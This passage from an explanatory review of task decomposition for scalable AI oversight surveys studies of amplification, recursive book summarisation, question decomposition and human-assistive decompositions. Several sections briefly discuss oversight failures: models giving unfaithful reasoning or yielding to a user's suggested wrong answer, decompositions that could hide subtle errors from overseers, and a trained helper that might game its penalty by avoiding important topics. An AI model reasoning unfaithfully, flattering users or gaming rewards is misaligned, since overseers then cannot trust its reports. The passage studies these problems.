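The reply is weaker when a decomposition has an accuracy ceiling. Suppose the four narrow questions omit a fact that changes the answer in 7% of cases, and the overseer always gets those cases wrong. The decomposition then gives about 76%, which still beats 75%, so it passes. Even with perfect sub-answers, it can't exceed 93%. More training on the same four questions can't recover the missing fact, and the overseer may not suspect a problem, because gains would shrink near the end even without the omission.

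The test also depends on who applies it. Christiano and colleagues argue that a copy of the assistant that sees the sub-answers will do better than one that does not. This is plausible if the copy can judge how far to trust them. In the example, an overseer who relied on the two broad sub-answers did three points worse than one who ignored them. Without known answers, it is hard to tell a decomposition that helps slightly from one that hurts slightly.

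### When the decomposition defines the task

All of this assumes that there is a right answer that other answers can be closer to or further from. In iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues write, "the objective is implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies" of the assistant, so what makes an answer good depends on how the person combines the sub-answers. They do not claim that closeness to the right answer can always be measured.

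This makes the choice of decomposition matter much more. Suppose two overseers have to choose between two drafts of a leaflet about a medicine. The assistant scores both drafts out of ten, and everyone agrees that the scores are correct.

| Draft | Accuracy on benefits | Accuracy on side effects | Accuracy on dosage | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

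One overseer asks about accuracy, clarity and brevity and takes the average. The first draft gets 6.3 and the second gets 8, so the second wins. The other overseer asks about benefits, side effects, dosage and clarity. Now the first draft gets 8 and the second gets 6.8, so the first wins. (These numbers are invented too.)

No sub-answer was wrong, so a better assistant would not make the overseers agree. Training would make each overseer's assistant more reliable at reproducing the verdict that overseer's questions lead to. The "help at all" reply doesn't apply here, because each overseer's sub-questions help to reach a different answer, and there is no standard outside the two lists for judging which answer is better.

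The overseers could get an outside measure by giving both leaflets to patients and testing what they understood a week later. They could then see which list predicted the results. At least for informing patients, the choice between the lists would then be merely blind, and they could correct it. Similarly, the repeated questions in *OmniVerifier-C1* counted as a fault because their extra weight moved the grade away from a reference score.

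The second overseer arguably counted accuracy three times. If the three accuracy questions share a single weight, that overseer's averages become 7 and 7.5, and the second draft wins. But the overseers' disagreement is about whether accuracy should count once or three times in a leaflet about medicine. Adjusting the weights only moves the choice from the list of questions to the way of combining the scores, which is also part of the decomposition.

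It might be more useful to run both lists and look for disagreement. Disagreement would reveal that the list of questions contained a value judgement, which a person could then make deliberately, though it would not show which draft is better. Most large questions will need some deliberate value judgements. People eventually learn what a building project cost, so they can find out if they blindly chose a poor way of estimating it, but they don't learn how much a quiet street is worth in the same way.

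### How people divide planning tasks

People may still divide tasks systematically. When a task has a clear goal and a complete map, researchers can calculate which decomposition is best and compare it with what people choose. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for journeys through small networks. Its everyday example is a walk from work to the post office. If you already know the way from a café to the post office, it may be easier to plan a route to the café first, even if the whole walk is slightly longer.

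Their standard for a good decomposition weighs the length of the route against the effort of planning it. A planner at point *s* who aims for an intermediate point *z*, or subgoal, receives

*R*(*s*, *z*) = −(expected length of the route) − (expected planning time).

For a journey to a goal *g*, the planner may use any subgoals from a set *Z*, or none, and picks the sequence with the highest total:

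*V*(*s*) = max over *z* in *Z* or *z* = *g* of [*R*(*s*, *z*) + *V*(*z*)], with *V*(*g*) = 0.

The value of the set *Z* is the average of *V* over all the journeys someone might have to make. The best decomposition is the set with the highest average.

Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the planner searches. On a large open grid, a planner that explores outwards in every direction may have to examine up to 221 squares to find a goal ten steps away. A subgoal halfway splits this into two five-step searches of at most 61 squares each, or 122 in total. But a subgoal usually makes the journey longer for a planner that wanders at random, because it might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. As in the example with the four narrow and two broad questions, a decomposition that helps one solver can hurt another.

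Correa and colleagues compared their account with earlier theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight points with two-way links. They also recruited people online, each to learn one of 30 such networks. Each participant made 60 journeys, half of them to a neighbouring point, and saw only the links from their current position. They saw the full map after every four journeys. Afterwards, participants said which points they would use as subgoals. The researchers analysed only the 806 people who had travelled efficiently enough.

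Among the theories that define an optimal decomposition, the one based on how much computation planning requires predicted people's choices best. This version assumed a planner that searches all routes up to one step long, then all routes up to two steps, and so on. Betweenness centrality, a simple heuristic that favours points on many of the shortest routes between other points, predicted people's choices even better. Its predictions are close to those of the planning theory. Participants who used subgoals more often tended to take shorter routes, although the correlation was modest (−0.29).

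People's choices of subgoal appear to follow a sensible principle. There is reason for some caution, because the instructions suggested that setting subgoals might help, and the main results rely on what people said about their subgoals. It is also unclear how participants chose their subgoals, since calculating betweenness centrality exactly means finding the best routes between all pairs of points, and Correa and colleagues doubt that anyone did this.

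Planning on a known map is also a rather favourable case. The theory assumes perfect knowledge of the network, and the participants had seen all of it 15 times by the end of their journeys. They knew when they had reached the goal, and every extra step counted against them. The person asking about the bees doesn't know the range of possible explanations, and the overseers of the medical leaflet don't have an agreed goal. People who choose subgoals well in a familiar network may not do so in either of these cases.

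Even with a complete map, finding the best decomposition by brute force takes more computation than solving the task. This supports part of the critics' argument, at least for planning tasks. Correa and colleagues suggest that people avoid this search by using heuristics, or by learning the value of subgoals that many tasks share. For example, the café is a more useful subgoal than the post office because it lies on the way to more places. Similarly, an overseer could justify putting more work into a decomposition if the same rule applied to many questions.

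## Decomposing by fixed rules and written examples

Designers who expect many similar questions can work out one decomposition in advance and apply it every time, so that neither the overseer nor the assistant has to choose sub-questions. OpenAI tried this in 2021 on summarising novels, which takes a person more than a working day per book.

### Cutting up a book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used versions of GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 1,500 words.) The average book in their training set had more than 100,000 words. A short program divided each book by the following rule:

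1. If the text is short enough, the model summarises it directly.
2. If the text is too long, the program cuts it into pieces of similar length and applies the rule to each piece.
3. Once every piece has a summary, the program joins the summaries and the model summarises the result.

A typical book yields about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each. The program joins their summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which gives about 20 second-level summaries. It then joins up to eight of those at a time, and the model usually summarizes the whole book in the third round of joining. The program cuts at blank lines and chapter ends when it can, and picks at random if several places are possible.

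A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives summaries of earlier text from the same level, as many as fit in its context window. Wu and colleagues tried including the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because it took up too much of the window.

They describe the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. The program decomposes every question, so the model learns only to answer.

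Training proceeds one node of the tree at a time. The overseer, a paid labeller, sees the passage or the joined summaries at that node and either writes a summary or picks the better of two. The model first learns to imitate the written summaries, then trains by reinforcement learning against a reward model of the labellers' preferences. Each node's reward affects only that node. If the summary of one passage omits the murderer's name, its reward does not fall when the summary of the whole book turns out wrong.

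Overseers also judge each summary only against the text at its own node. A summary near the top can therefore get full marks even if it repeats a mistake from a summary lower down. Wu and colleagues would have preferred overseers to judge it against the book, consulting the text when necessary, but the models could not take in enough text and the labellers' task would have been harder.

### What the rule saved and how good the summaries were

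Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, while writing a summary for a single node generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that collecting data on whole books would take over 50 times more labour per data point. The labour that produced 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 books. A label for one node carries less information than a label for a whole book, so the real saving is probably smaller, but it is hard to see how they could have trained the model otherwise.

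For the final evaluation, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. These ratings were an outside measure because the labellers judged the final summary knowing the whole book. The reading took nearly 1,000 hours, which was practical for a test but not for training.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Labellers gave some human-written summaries the same scores, and according to the paper's abstract, the model matched human quality on about 5% of books. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on their joint summary, did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. This is an advantage of a uniform rule, because the task is nearly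 the same at every node.

### Which failures came from the cuts

Wu and colleagues found that changing only the random number used to decide where to cut a book produced "significant variation in the summaries". They do not say whether some summaries were better than others, and they averaged the ratings for each book. The choice of where to cut might therefore not affect quality, or it might affect quality but be made without knowing which cuts are better. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir opens with his election as president, while another never mentions his presidency. The different cuts might explain this, but so might a difference between the models that wrote the summaries.

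The best-known mistake is in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Starting the passage a few paragraphs earlier might have included the dance. But the model also had summaries of the earlier passages, which either left out the dance or mentioned it without preventing the mistake. Wu and colleagues blame the lack of context in general, and they report nothing that distinguishes between these explanations. Summarising the chapter again with different cuts would have been a simple test.

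Other failures would occur no matter where the program cut the text. A novel may build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in the summary of its passage. A clue in a mystery may seem unimportant until the last chapter. A different instruction might help. If the overseer asked of every passage how two characters felt about each other, there would be a reason to keep the details that show it.

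The summaries also tended to read as lists of events. Wu and colleagues think more training at the top of the tree could in theory fix this, but found such training difficult. The most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Pronouns and long dialogues contributed to this, and joining summaries probably made it worse. A cut mid-conversation could separate "she" from the name it refers to, but Wu and colleagues did not count how often that happened.

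Some errors had nothing to do with decomposition. One summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy, which the model must have learned about in its earlier training. Wu and colleagues also found that their largest model wrote worse summaries after they trained it on more data from the full tree. They had no good explanation for this and could not rule out a bug.

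Errors also accumulated up the tree, so summaries of whole books scored well below summaries at any single node. Wu and colleagues later concluded that they should have started with shorter passages, because the model would have shown progress sooner. But shorter passages require more merging, which adds mistakes. Many current models can take in a whole novel at once, but the trade-off between shorter passages and less merging still arises for any material too long for the model or the overseer.

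### Teaching by a few written examples

A book can be cut by length, but not every task divides so easily. A less rigid approach is to put a few worked decompositions in a model's prompt and let it continue the pattern. In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues used this approach at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They tested whether sub-questions would make a model's stated reasoning more *faithful*, meaning closer to the process that actually produces its answer. The model had the same base as Claude 1.3.

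They compared three ways of reasoning before answering. In chain of thought, the model writes out its steps freely. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes sub-questions and answers them one after another in a single text. In factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate context that contains neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. For example, to decide whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model has to say how big a pouch is without seeing the question about Scooby-Doo. If a later sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the model copies that answer into it. When it has enough information, it receives all the sub-questions and answers and chooses a final answer.

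The results are averages over 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

| Method | Accuracy | Final answers that changed after someone corrupted the reasoning | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 72.8% | – | 34.1 points |
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
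| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

For the third column, the researchers had a model insert a mistake into the reasoning and continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely much on that reasoning. Both forms of decomposition were considerably more faithful than chain of thought by this test.

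In the last column, however, writing sub-questions in a single context made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion than free reasoning did, so the protection seems to come from answering in separate contexts. Answering that way lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought. In another test of bias, where "A" was the right answer to every example in the prompt, the three methods hardly differed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues caution that they have no direct access to the model's real reasoning and that they tested only one model.

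Answering sub-questions in separate contexts protects the answers from bias, but not the choice of sub-questions. The model writes the sub-questions with the original question and anything the user has suggested in its context, so it could write only sub-questions about facts that favour the suggested answer.

The rule came from 14 worked examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues began with a few simple ones and added others as they noticed failures, such as sub-questions that made no sense on their own. The model picked up habits from the examples, often asking about each possible answer in turn as they do. The experiment varied how the model used its sub-questions, but not which 14 examples it learned from, so it is unclear how much another set would have changed the results.

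### Rewriting the rule after inspecting failures

Ought turned this kind of patching into a method. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, start with a minimal decomposition, run it on papers for which they know the right answers, and examine the record of every step to find out where it failed. They then rewrite the failing step, often by dividing it further, and repeat. On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose on all three of their tasks:

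- describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 25% to 65%
- reporting how well participants kept to their treatment, from 53% to 70%
- answering questions about research papers on language processing, from the Qasper collection, from 38% to 69%.

The placebo figures rest on only 20 descriptions, so they amount to a rise from 5 correct to 13.

The first rule for the placebo task had two steps. One model picked the most relevant paragraph, and another answered from it. When the question was only whether a trial had used a placebo, this rule was right 71% of the time. Every error was a missed placebo, and each time the first step had failed to find the clearest passage. Reppert and colleagues then wrote a new decomposition that followed their own reasoning as readers. One branch listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any of them received a placebo. The other asked the same question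 about each paragraph and combined the answers.

Accuracy rose to 98%, but the records showed that almost all of the improvement came from going through the paragraphs. The branch about groups, the more thoughtful half of the decomposition, added little because whenever it found a possible placebo, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, and so it gave no clear verdict. Reppert and colleagues then tried a crude rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" (a trial in which people know what they are taking). It scored 94%, though it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

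Something similar happened with the question of how well participants kept to their treatment. A better way of selecting paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Adding a seemingly sensible step to remove redundant paragraphs then lowered it to 54%. A change to how the model wrote its answers brought it to 70%.

Reppert and colleagues could discard the steps that didn't help because they always had the correct answers. Without those answers, they might well have kept the branch about groups, which resembled how a careful reader works. Inspecting a record can show where a wrong answer came from, but only if someone already knows the answer is wrong.

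### Examples from other tasks

Writing new examples for each task takes effort, and an overseer facing an unfamiliar question may not know what a good example would look like. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, tested whether examples from other tasks could be used instead. They prompted Llama 3 70B to act as the manager of a few workers who will not see the original problem. The model either declares the problem simple enough for one worker or lists sub-problems. It can split the data, for example by giving each worker part of a list, or split the task into different steps. One sub-problem can also use the answer to another. The same model then solves the sub-problems and merges the results.

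One test gave lists of words and asked for the letter at a given position in each word. For example, the second letters of "apple, stone, river" are "p t i". Some prompts contained examples of this task, while others contained generic examples from areas such as arithmetic, coding and general knowledge. Each figure is the accuracy on 100 lists.

| Words in the list | Examples of the same task | Generic examples |
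|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% |
| 20 | 85% | 71% |
| 50 | 80% | 42% |
| 70 | 84% | 28% |
| 90 | 45% | 11% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the wording of the problem and the method for solving the pieces also differed. Even so, generic examples were enough for the model to divide a task it had no examples of. Given similar amounts of computation, decomposition began to outperform repeated step-by-step attempts at a list length somewhere between 10 and 20 words with generic examples, and between 20 and 50 words with examples of the same task. On shorter lists, the step-by-step attempts did better.

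With generic examples, the model always divided the lists correctly, whatever their length. The errors came from solving and merging. On 90-word lists, it solved 90% of the undivided pieces and performed 81% of the merges correctly, which left few lists without an error. The earlier condition for beating a direct answer of accuracy *d*, *pᵏ* > *d*, assumed perfect splitting and merging. If they succeed with probabilities *s* and *m*, the left side becomes *s* × *m* × *pᵏ*. No factor can exceed 1, so decomposition beats a direct answer only if *s* × *m* is greater than *d* and every piece is easier than the whole.

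A correct split can still be a poor one. With examples of the same task, the model made about 20 calls per 50-word list but only about 10 per 90-word list. It probably stopped dividing the longer lists sooner, which left longer pieces, and its accuracy on undivided pieces fell from 98% to 87%.

A bad decomposition can also go unnoticed because the final answer is right. In a second test, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and reverse the list. It once told a worker to replace "each word" without including any words, and the worker asked for the list. The prompt for merging allows the model to correct mistakes, so at that step it solved the whole problem itself and got the right answer without any help from the decomposition.

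### The same division for every question

The rule for cutting up books fits in a few lines of code, and anyone who can read them can see how the program will divide a new book. Given the same random number, it makes the same cuts. A person can often trace a false statement in the final summary back through the tree to a particular passage. By contrast, an overseer can read all 14 written examples but still has to run the model to find out which sub-questions it will ask about a new question.

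A fixed rule cuts a book the same way whatever the reader wants to know. If a reader asks who inherits the house at the end of a novel, the model may leave the will out of its summary because nothing marked it as important. Wu and colleagues tried adding the reader's question to the instruction at every node. The final text then contained the correct answer to 29 of 100 sampled questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The cutting rule had not changed, so part of what looks like a limit of decomposition came from using a generic instruction. Adding the question took a lot of computation, because the model had to go through the whole tree again for each one.

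Designers can write rules with more conditions, such as one that divides a computer program by the complexity of its parts, but they still have to foresee which features of a question will matter. A single rule can also give uneven results. Six of the 40 books in the final evaluation were non-fiction, and five of those were among the seven whose summaries scored highest. Novels may be harder to summarise, or cutting a book by length may do more harm to novels.

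Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned decomposition might ease some of these problems, but leave open whether a model could learn one for hard real-world tasks. Their own training could not have taught a model where to cut the book, because it rewarded each summary only for how well it condensed the text it was given.

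## Learning from people which decompositions help them

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) got a training signal that depends on where the divisions fall. They took faulty programs written by a language model, divided each one in several ways, and recorded how quickly and fully programmers repaired each version.

In competitive programming, contestants write a short program to solve a difficult puzzle, and hidden unit tests check whether it works. Decomposing a program here means splitting it into functions, each with a description of its sub-task. The overseer is the programmer, whose corrected version of the program could later serve as a training example.

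### Assistive value

Wen and colleagues call their measure *assistive value*. Let *A* be a decomposed program and *A*ₜ the version that a person has after *t* minutes of repair. Its assistive value is

η(*A*) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*A*ₜ) d*t*,

where eval is the share of unit tests that the program passes at that moment and *T* is the length of the period. On a graph of tests passed against time, this is the area under the curve.

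Suppose two people each have 60 minutes to repair differently divided versions of the same program. The first version passes no tests for the first 10 minutes, half of them for the next 20, and all of them for the last 30, so it scores 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 30 = 40. The second passes none for the first 40 minutes and all of them for the last 20, so it scores 20. Both people end with a correct program, but the first finishes sooner and has a partly working program before then.

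Which version scores higher can depend on the length of the period, *T*. Suppose one version lets people pass 60% of the tests from minute 5 but never more, while another lets them pass all of the tests, but only from minute 30. Over 60 minutes, the first scores higher, 33 to 30. Over 90 minutes, the second does, 60 to 51. The choice of *T* therefore determines how much a quick partial repair is worth compared with a slow complete one. Wen and colleagues do not give a value for *T*. Their instructions let people stop after 30 minutes, yet some of the repair times they report are over an hour.

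Splitting a program could also change what it does, which would leave people with an easier or harder bug to fix. To prevent this, the researchers accepted a decomposition only if its outputs on the test cases matched those of the original program. After eight failed attempts, they used the undivided program.

Every point on the curve comes from unit tests, so calculating assistive value requires an outside measure that can score unfinished work. The two overseers who disagreed about the medical leaflet could not have used assistive value to decide which list of questions was better, because they would first have had to agree on a replacement for the tests.

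### Five pairs of repairs

Wen and colleagues sampled five decompositions of each program from a mix of language models, including GPT-4. Programmers repaired the different versions, and nobody worked on the same problem twice. After each repair, the programmer wrote a critique of how the decomposition had helped or hindered them. The researchers then looked for pairs of decompositions of the same program with very different assistive values, where the strengths one programmer described matched the weaknesses the other described. They ended up with five pairs, which were their only training data.

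One pair concerns a puzzle about *n* chests of coins, numbered from 1. On each move, a player picks a number *x* and takes one coin from each of chests *x*, 2*x* and 2*x* + 1, all of which must exist. The program has to find the smallest number of moves that empties every chest, or print −1 if that is impossible. This happens when there is only one chest, because no move is allowed, and when the number of chests is even, because no move takes a coin from the last one.

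The less helpful decomposition checked for an even number in one function and for a single chest in another. It also put minor steps, such as adding zeros to a list, in their own functions. The more helpful one checked for both impossible cases in one function and counted moves in another. People could quickly see that the first function was correct, so the mistake had to be in the counting. The critique for this pair advises dividing programs "around logical breakpoints, but not syntax".

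GPT-4 then does three tasks, each with examples from these pairs in its prompt. First, it predicts the critique a programmer would write of a decomposition it made with a basic prompt. It then rewrites the decomposition to answer that critique, changing nothing else. Finally, it ranks the rewritten candidates by how much it predicts they will help and keeps the best. A person can edit the critique before GPT-4 rewrites the decomposition, for example to ask it to divide one difficult step further.

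The critique seems to matter. When Wen and colleagues compared the full method with a version that skipped the critique, the full method won 58.8% of the comparisons and the other version won 35.3%. However, the comparisons used the ranking model, not people, to pick the winners, so they don't show directly that people would repair programs faster.

The learned rule is a prompt, much like the 14 worked examples that Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote, and GPT-4 itself does not change. But here a decomposition counted as a good example only if someone had repaired the program faster or more fully with it. Wen and colleagues also distilled the method into a smaller model, Code-LLaMA-13B, by training it on the decompositions that GPT-4 had chosen. The ranking model ranked the smaller model's decompositions above those that GPT-4 produced with a basic prompt, but again no one timed people using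 them.

### How much the decompositions helped

Wen and colleagues recruited 30 Python programmers, mostly college students, who worked for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads in informatics. The other 19 could solve medium-level practice problems but few hard ones. The test used 30 competition problems that GPT-4's program had failed to solve.

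| Programmers | Fully repaired, undivided program | Fully repaired, learned decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% (9 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |
| Experts | 56.7% (17 of 30) | 90% (27 of 30) |

With help, non-experts solved more than twice as many problems, an increase of 33.3 percentage points (given in the abstract as "33.3% more problems"). They also did slightly better than experts without help. The time non-experts needed to get programs to pass an average of 68% of the tests fell from 40 minutes to 12. Experts sped up by a factor of 2.4.

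These gains are relative to programs with no deliberate decomposition, so any sensible division might have produced some of the benefit. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested a heuristic that moved every loop and every "if" statement into its own function, and decompositions that GPT-4 produced from a basic prompt and examples the researchers had written. The learned decompositions led to faster and better repairs than either alternative.

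The heuristic reduced cyclomatic complexity, as its designers intended. This standard measure in software engineering rises with the number of branches and loops in code. On one of the two sets of problems, the heuristic's pieces had an average complexity of 2.0, compared with 2.4 for the learned decompositions and 5.5 for the undivided programs. It produced the simplest pieces and the largest number of them, but they did not help people much. Someone who repairs a program has to understand how the pieces fit together, and that gets harder as their number grows.

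Decomposition helped very little on problems that took non-experts less than 25 minutes to repair, but a lot on those that took more than 40 minutes. This is encouraging for a method meant for work that people find hard. But part of the difference may be a statistical artefact. If the researchers sorted the problems by how long the undivided programs took to repair, the hard group would include some that took long only because of a slow programmer or bad luck. Those problems would tend to take less time when measured again, even if the programs were still undivided.

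The learned decompositions also helped models judge programs. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at judging whether GPT-4's programs were correct rose from 6.1% to 22.4% on one set of problems, and GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own rose from 10.2% to 42.9%. All these scores are below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which would make sense if they covered only faulty programs and the models accepted most of them as correct. A decomposition that helps a person find a mistake may therefore also help a model that judges in the person's place.

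Wen and colleagues did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook. A tidy decomposition could conceivably make these errors harder to catch, because an overseer may read a function's description and trust that the code matches it. This question has become more important since the study, because newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes than the 2023 version of GPT-4, which solved under a fifth of one set of competition problems outright.

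### Choosing a decomposition before trying it

Measuring assistive value requires someone to do the repair. Showing people two decompositions and asking which would help more would take much less work. Wen and colleagues tested whether this works on pairs whose assistive values they had already measured. Three programmers looked at each pair without repairing anything, and their majority vote counted as the human choice.

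| Who or what chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| People, before any repair | 49.5% |
| Rule: lower cyclomatic complexity | 48.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no examples | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with examples | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 78.1% |

People chose no better than chance. They were programmers looking at programs, so unfamiliarity with this general kind of task does not explain the result.

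Wen and colleagues do not report how many pairs they tested. (The 50 pairs mentioned in the appendix were for a separate check on whether a model could match critiques.) If they tested 100, people's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 59%, so people might choose slightly better or slightly worse than chance. GPT-4's score with examples would be clearly above chance even with only 50 pairs. Its 11-point gain from the examples is less certain, and the four-point difference between GPT-3.5-turbo with examples and GPT-4 without them could easily be noise.

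Poor measurements are another possible explanation for the human score, but an unlikely one, because GPT-4 predicted more than three quarters of the outcomes. Different people repaired the two versions in a pair, so one version could look better only because a stronger programmer had worked on it. If that had happened in most pairs, nobody could have predicted the outcomes that accurately.

It is less clear that GPT-4 understands people's needs better than people do, because its examples showed what had helped earlier programmers, while the human judges apparently chose by intuition alone. A fairer comparison would show the judges the same five pairs before they chose. Even without examples, GPT-4 led the human judges by about 17 points, which would be substantial if the test was reasonably large.

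The human judges may have lacked experience. After repairing a program, people rated the learned decompositions as considerably more helpful than the others, which agreed with the measured results. Correa and colleagues' participants, who chose sensible subgoals, already knew their network well. The programmers, by contrast, had to choose between two divisions of an unfamiliar program without knowing where the bug was, and its location may determine which division helps.

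### Plans for questions nobody has answered yet

Wen and colleagues decompose a finished program. The program already contains an attempt at every part of the problem, so the method only has to draw boundaries between the parts. Most recursive oversight starts with an open question and requires choosing which subquestions to ask. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4 write its programs in separate functions from the start, the share of problems solved fell slightly, from 18.3% to 16.7%.

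In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) study a situation closer to that of an overseer with an open question. They gave 126 people 300 questions in mathematics and trivia, each with two step-by-step plans for answering it. For example, the first step for "where was the first tsar born?" might be to find out who the first tsar was. Language models wrote the plans to lead to a known answer without revealing it. Before each question, people picked the plan they thought would help them more, or declared a tie. They then had to follow one of the two plans, chosen at random, one step at a time, with a calculator or a search engine and a three-minute limit.

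Balepur and colleagues scored a plan by how often people's first answer was right and by how long correct answers took, so their measure combines success and speed as assistive value does. They also corrected for differences in skill. In their model, a person of skill θ answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where β is the difficulty of the question with that plan and γ determines how sharply skill matters. A similar equation relates skill and difficulty to the time taken. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful. If strong users happened to get one plan and weak users the other, a simple average would favour the first, while this method can make allowance for who used each.

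The table shows the share of questions on which each method picked the more helpful plan. A tie counted as half right, which pulls the scores toward 50%.

| Basis for choosing the plan | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's majority choice beforehand | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's prediction of what would help people | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Which plan helped a GPT-4o agent more | 57.3% | 62.7% |
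| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

If the 300 questions were split evenly between the two subjects, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. People's choices were again close to chance, this time on a different kind of task and with a different measure of help. People did about equally well whether they received the plan they had picked or the one they had rejected, so the reason isn't that they chose plans that suited them but not the majority.

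The results give less support to the idea that models choose better. GPT-4o was ahead of people by about seven points in mathematics and by less than one in trivia. But it had no examples of plans that had measurably helped, so the study did not test the part of Wen and colleagues' method that produced their highest score. Balepur and colleagues suggest training reward models on measured helpfulness as a next step.

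Some of the mistakes show why the choice is hard. One question asked which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. People preferred a plan that looked for the country in a single search. The other plan used two smaller searches, and the extra step looked unnecessary. But when someone tried the single search, the search engine returned an irrelevant page, while everyone who followed the two-search plan got the right answer.

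In another case, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in every game, and the question is how many three-point shots she averages per game. Most people preferred the plan that starts with season totals. It computes 345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points, or 45 three-point shots, which is three per game. The other plan divides by 15 first, which leaves 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points per game, or again three shots. Both plans are correct, but only 30% of people succeeded with the first, while everyone succeeded with the second, perhaps because its smaller numbers led to fewer mistakes.

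Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and the GPT-4o agent using the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. Checking that each sub-question is valid would therefore miss much of what makes a plan unhelpful. People also tended to favour plans with fewer steps. Shorter plans did tend to help in trivia, but in mathematics the number of steps had no detectable connection with how helpful a plan was.

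### Training a helper on cheaper signals

Measuring what helps people is expensive. At the 30 dollars an hour that Wen and colleagues paid, 177 hours of work costs about 5,300 dollars. Balepur and colleagues spent 4,000 dollars on their user study. Five good pairs may be enough for a prompt, but training by trial and error usually takes thousands of attempts, and a person would have to work through a task for each one.

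One alternative is to train a helper on data that is easier to collect and save the measurements for testing it. *Socratic* (2025) did this with an AI coach for human teams, a task unrelated to decomposition. It trained the coach on data about how teams behave, then compared the scores of teams with and without it. Each intervention carried a penalty, so the coach could not raise the score by interrupting constantly. Assistive value has a similar safeguard, since the time people spend reading a complicated decomposition counts against it.

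In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a helper on users' replies instead. A user asks for a website in a sentence or two, and the system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions, such as how to display a list. At each decision, the helper asks multiple-choice or ranking questions, and the user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". The system revises the rest of the tree after each decision and finally writes a specification. Its score is the share of the user's real requirements that it meets.

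Even without special training, GPT-5 averaged 67% with this method on a test of 37 requests, compared with 50% in an ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask the questions, with a penalty equal to the share of "don't care" replies. These replies take almost no extra effort to collect because users give them as they answer, but they show only which questions seemed irrelevant to users, not which ones helped. A model trained this way could improve its reward by avoiding an important subject that users find dull.

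| Training of the helper | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.7% |
| With the penalty for "don't care" | 53.6% |
| With the penalty and an evaluator's scores | 55.9% |

The penalty alone added less than one point. The researchers had trained the helper on only two of the five sections of the specification, and its score fell on two of the remaining three. Most of the improvement came after they added scores from an evaluator that compared the answers and the finished document with what the user wanted, which they had written out in advance. The evaluator and the users were all language models, with DeepSeek-R1 playing users who knew what they wanted but not how to specify it.

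The training also did not teach decomposition. A separate model, o4-mini, revised the tree, and the helper learned only what to ask at each point. Zhou and colleagues list training both together as future work. Their only test with a real user involved one person and ten requests. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, but GPT-5 asked the questions, not the trained helper.

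## Training models to choose decompositions by reward

A *recursive agent* is a model that can hand sub-tasks to new copies of itself while it works, so it builds the tree itself, unlike the helper that Zhou and colleagues trained. Reinforcement learning can teach it to do this by rewarding it when tasks succeed, so nobody has to write example decompositions or time people using them.

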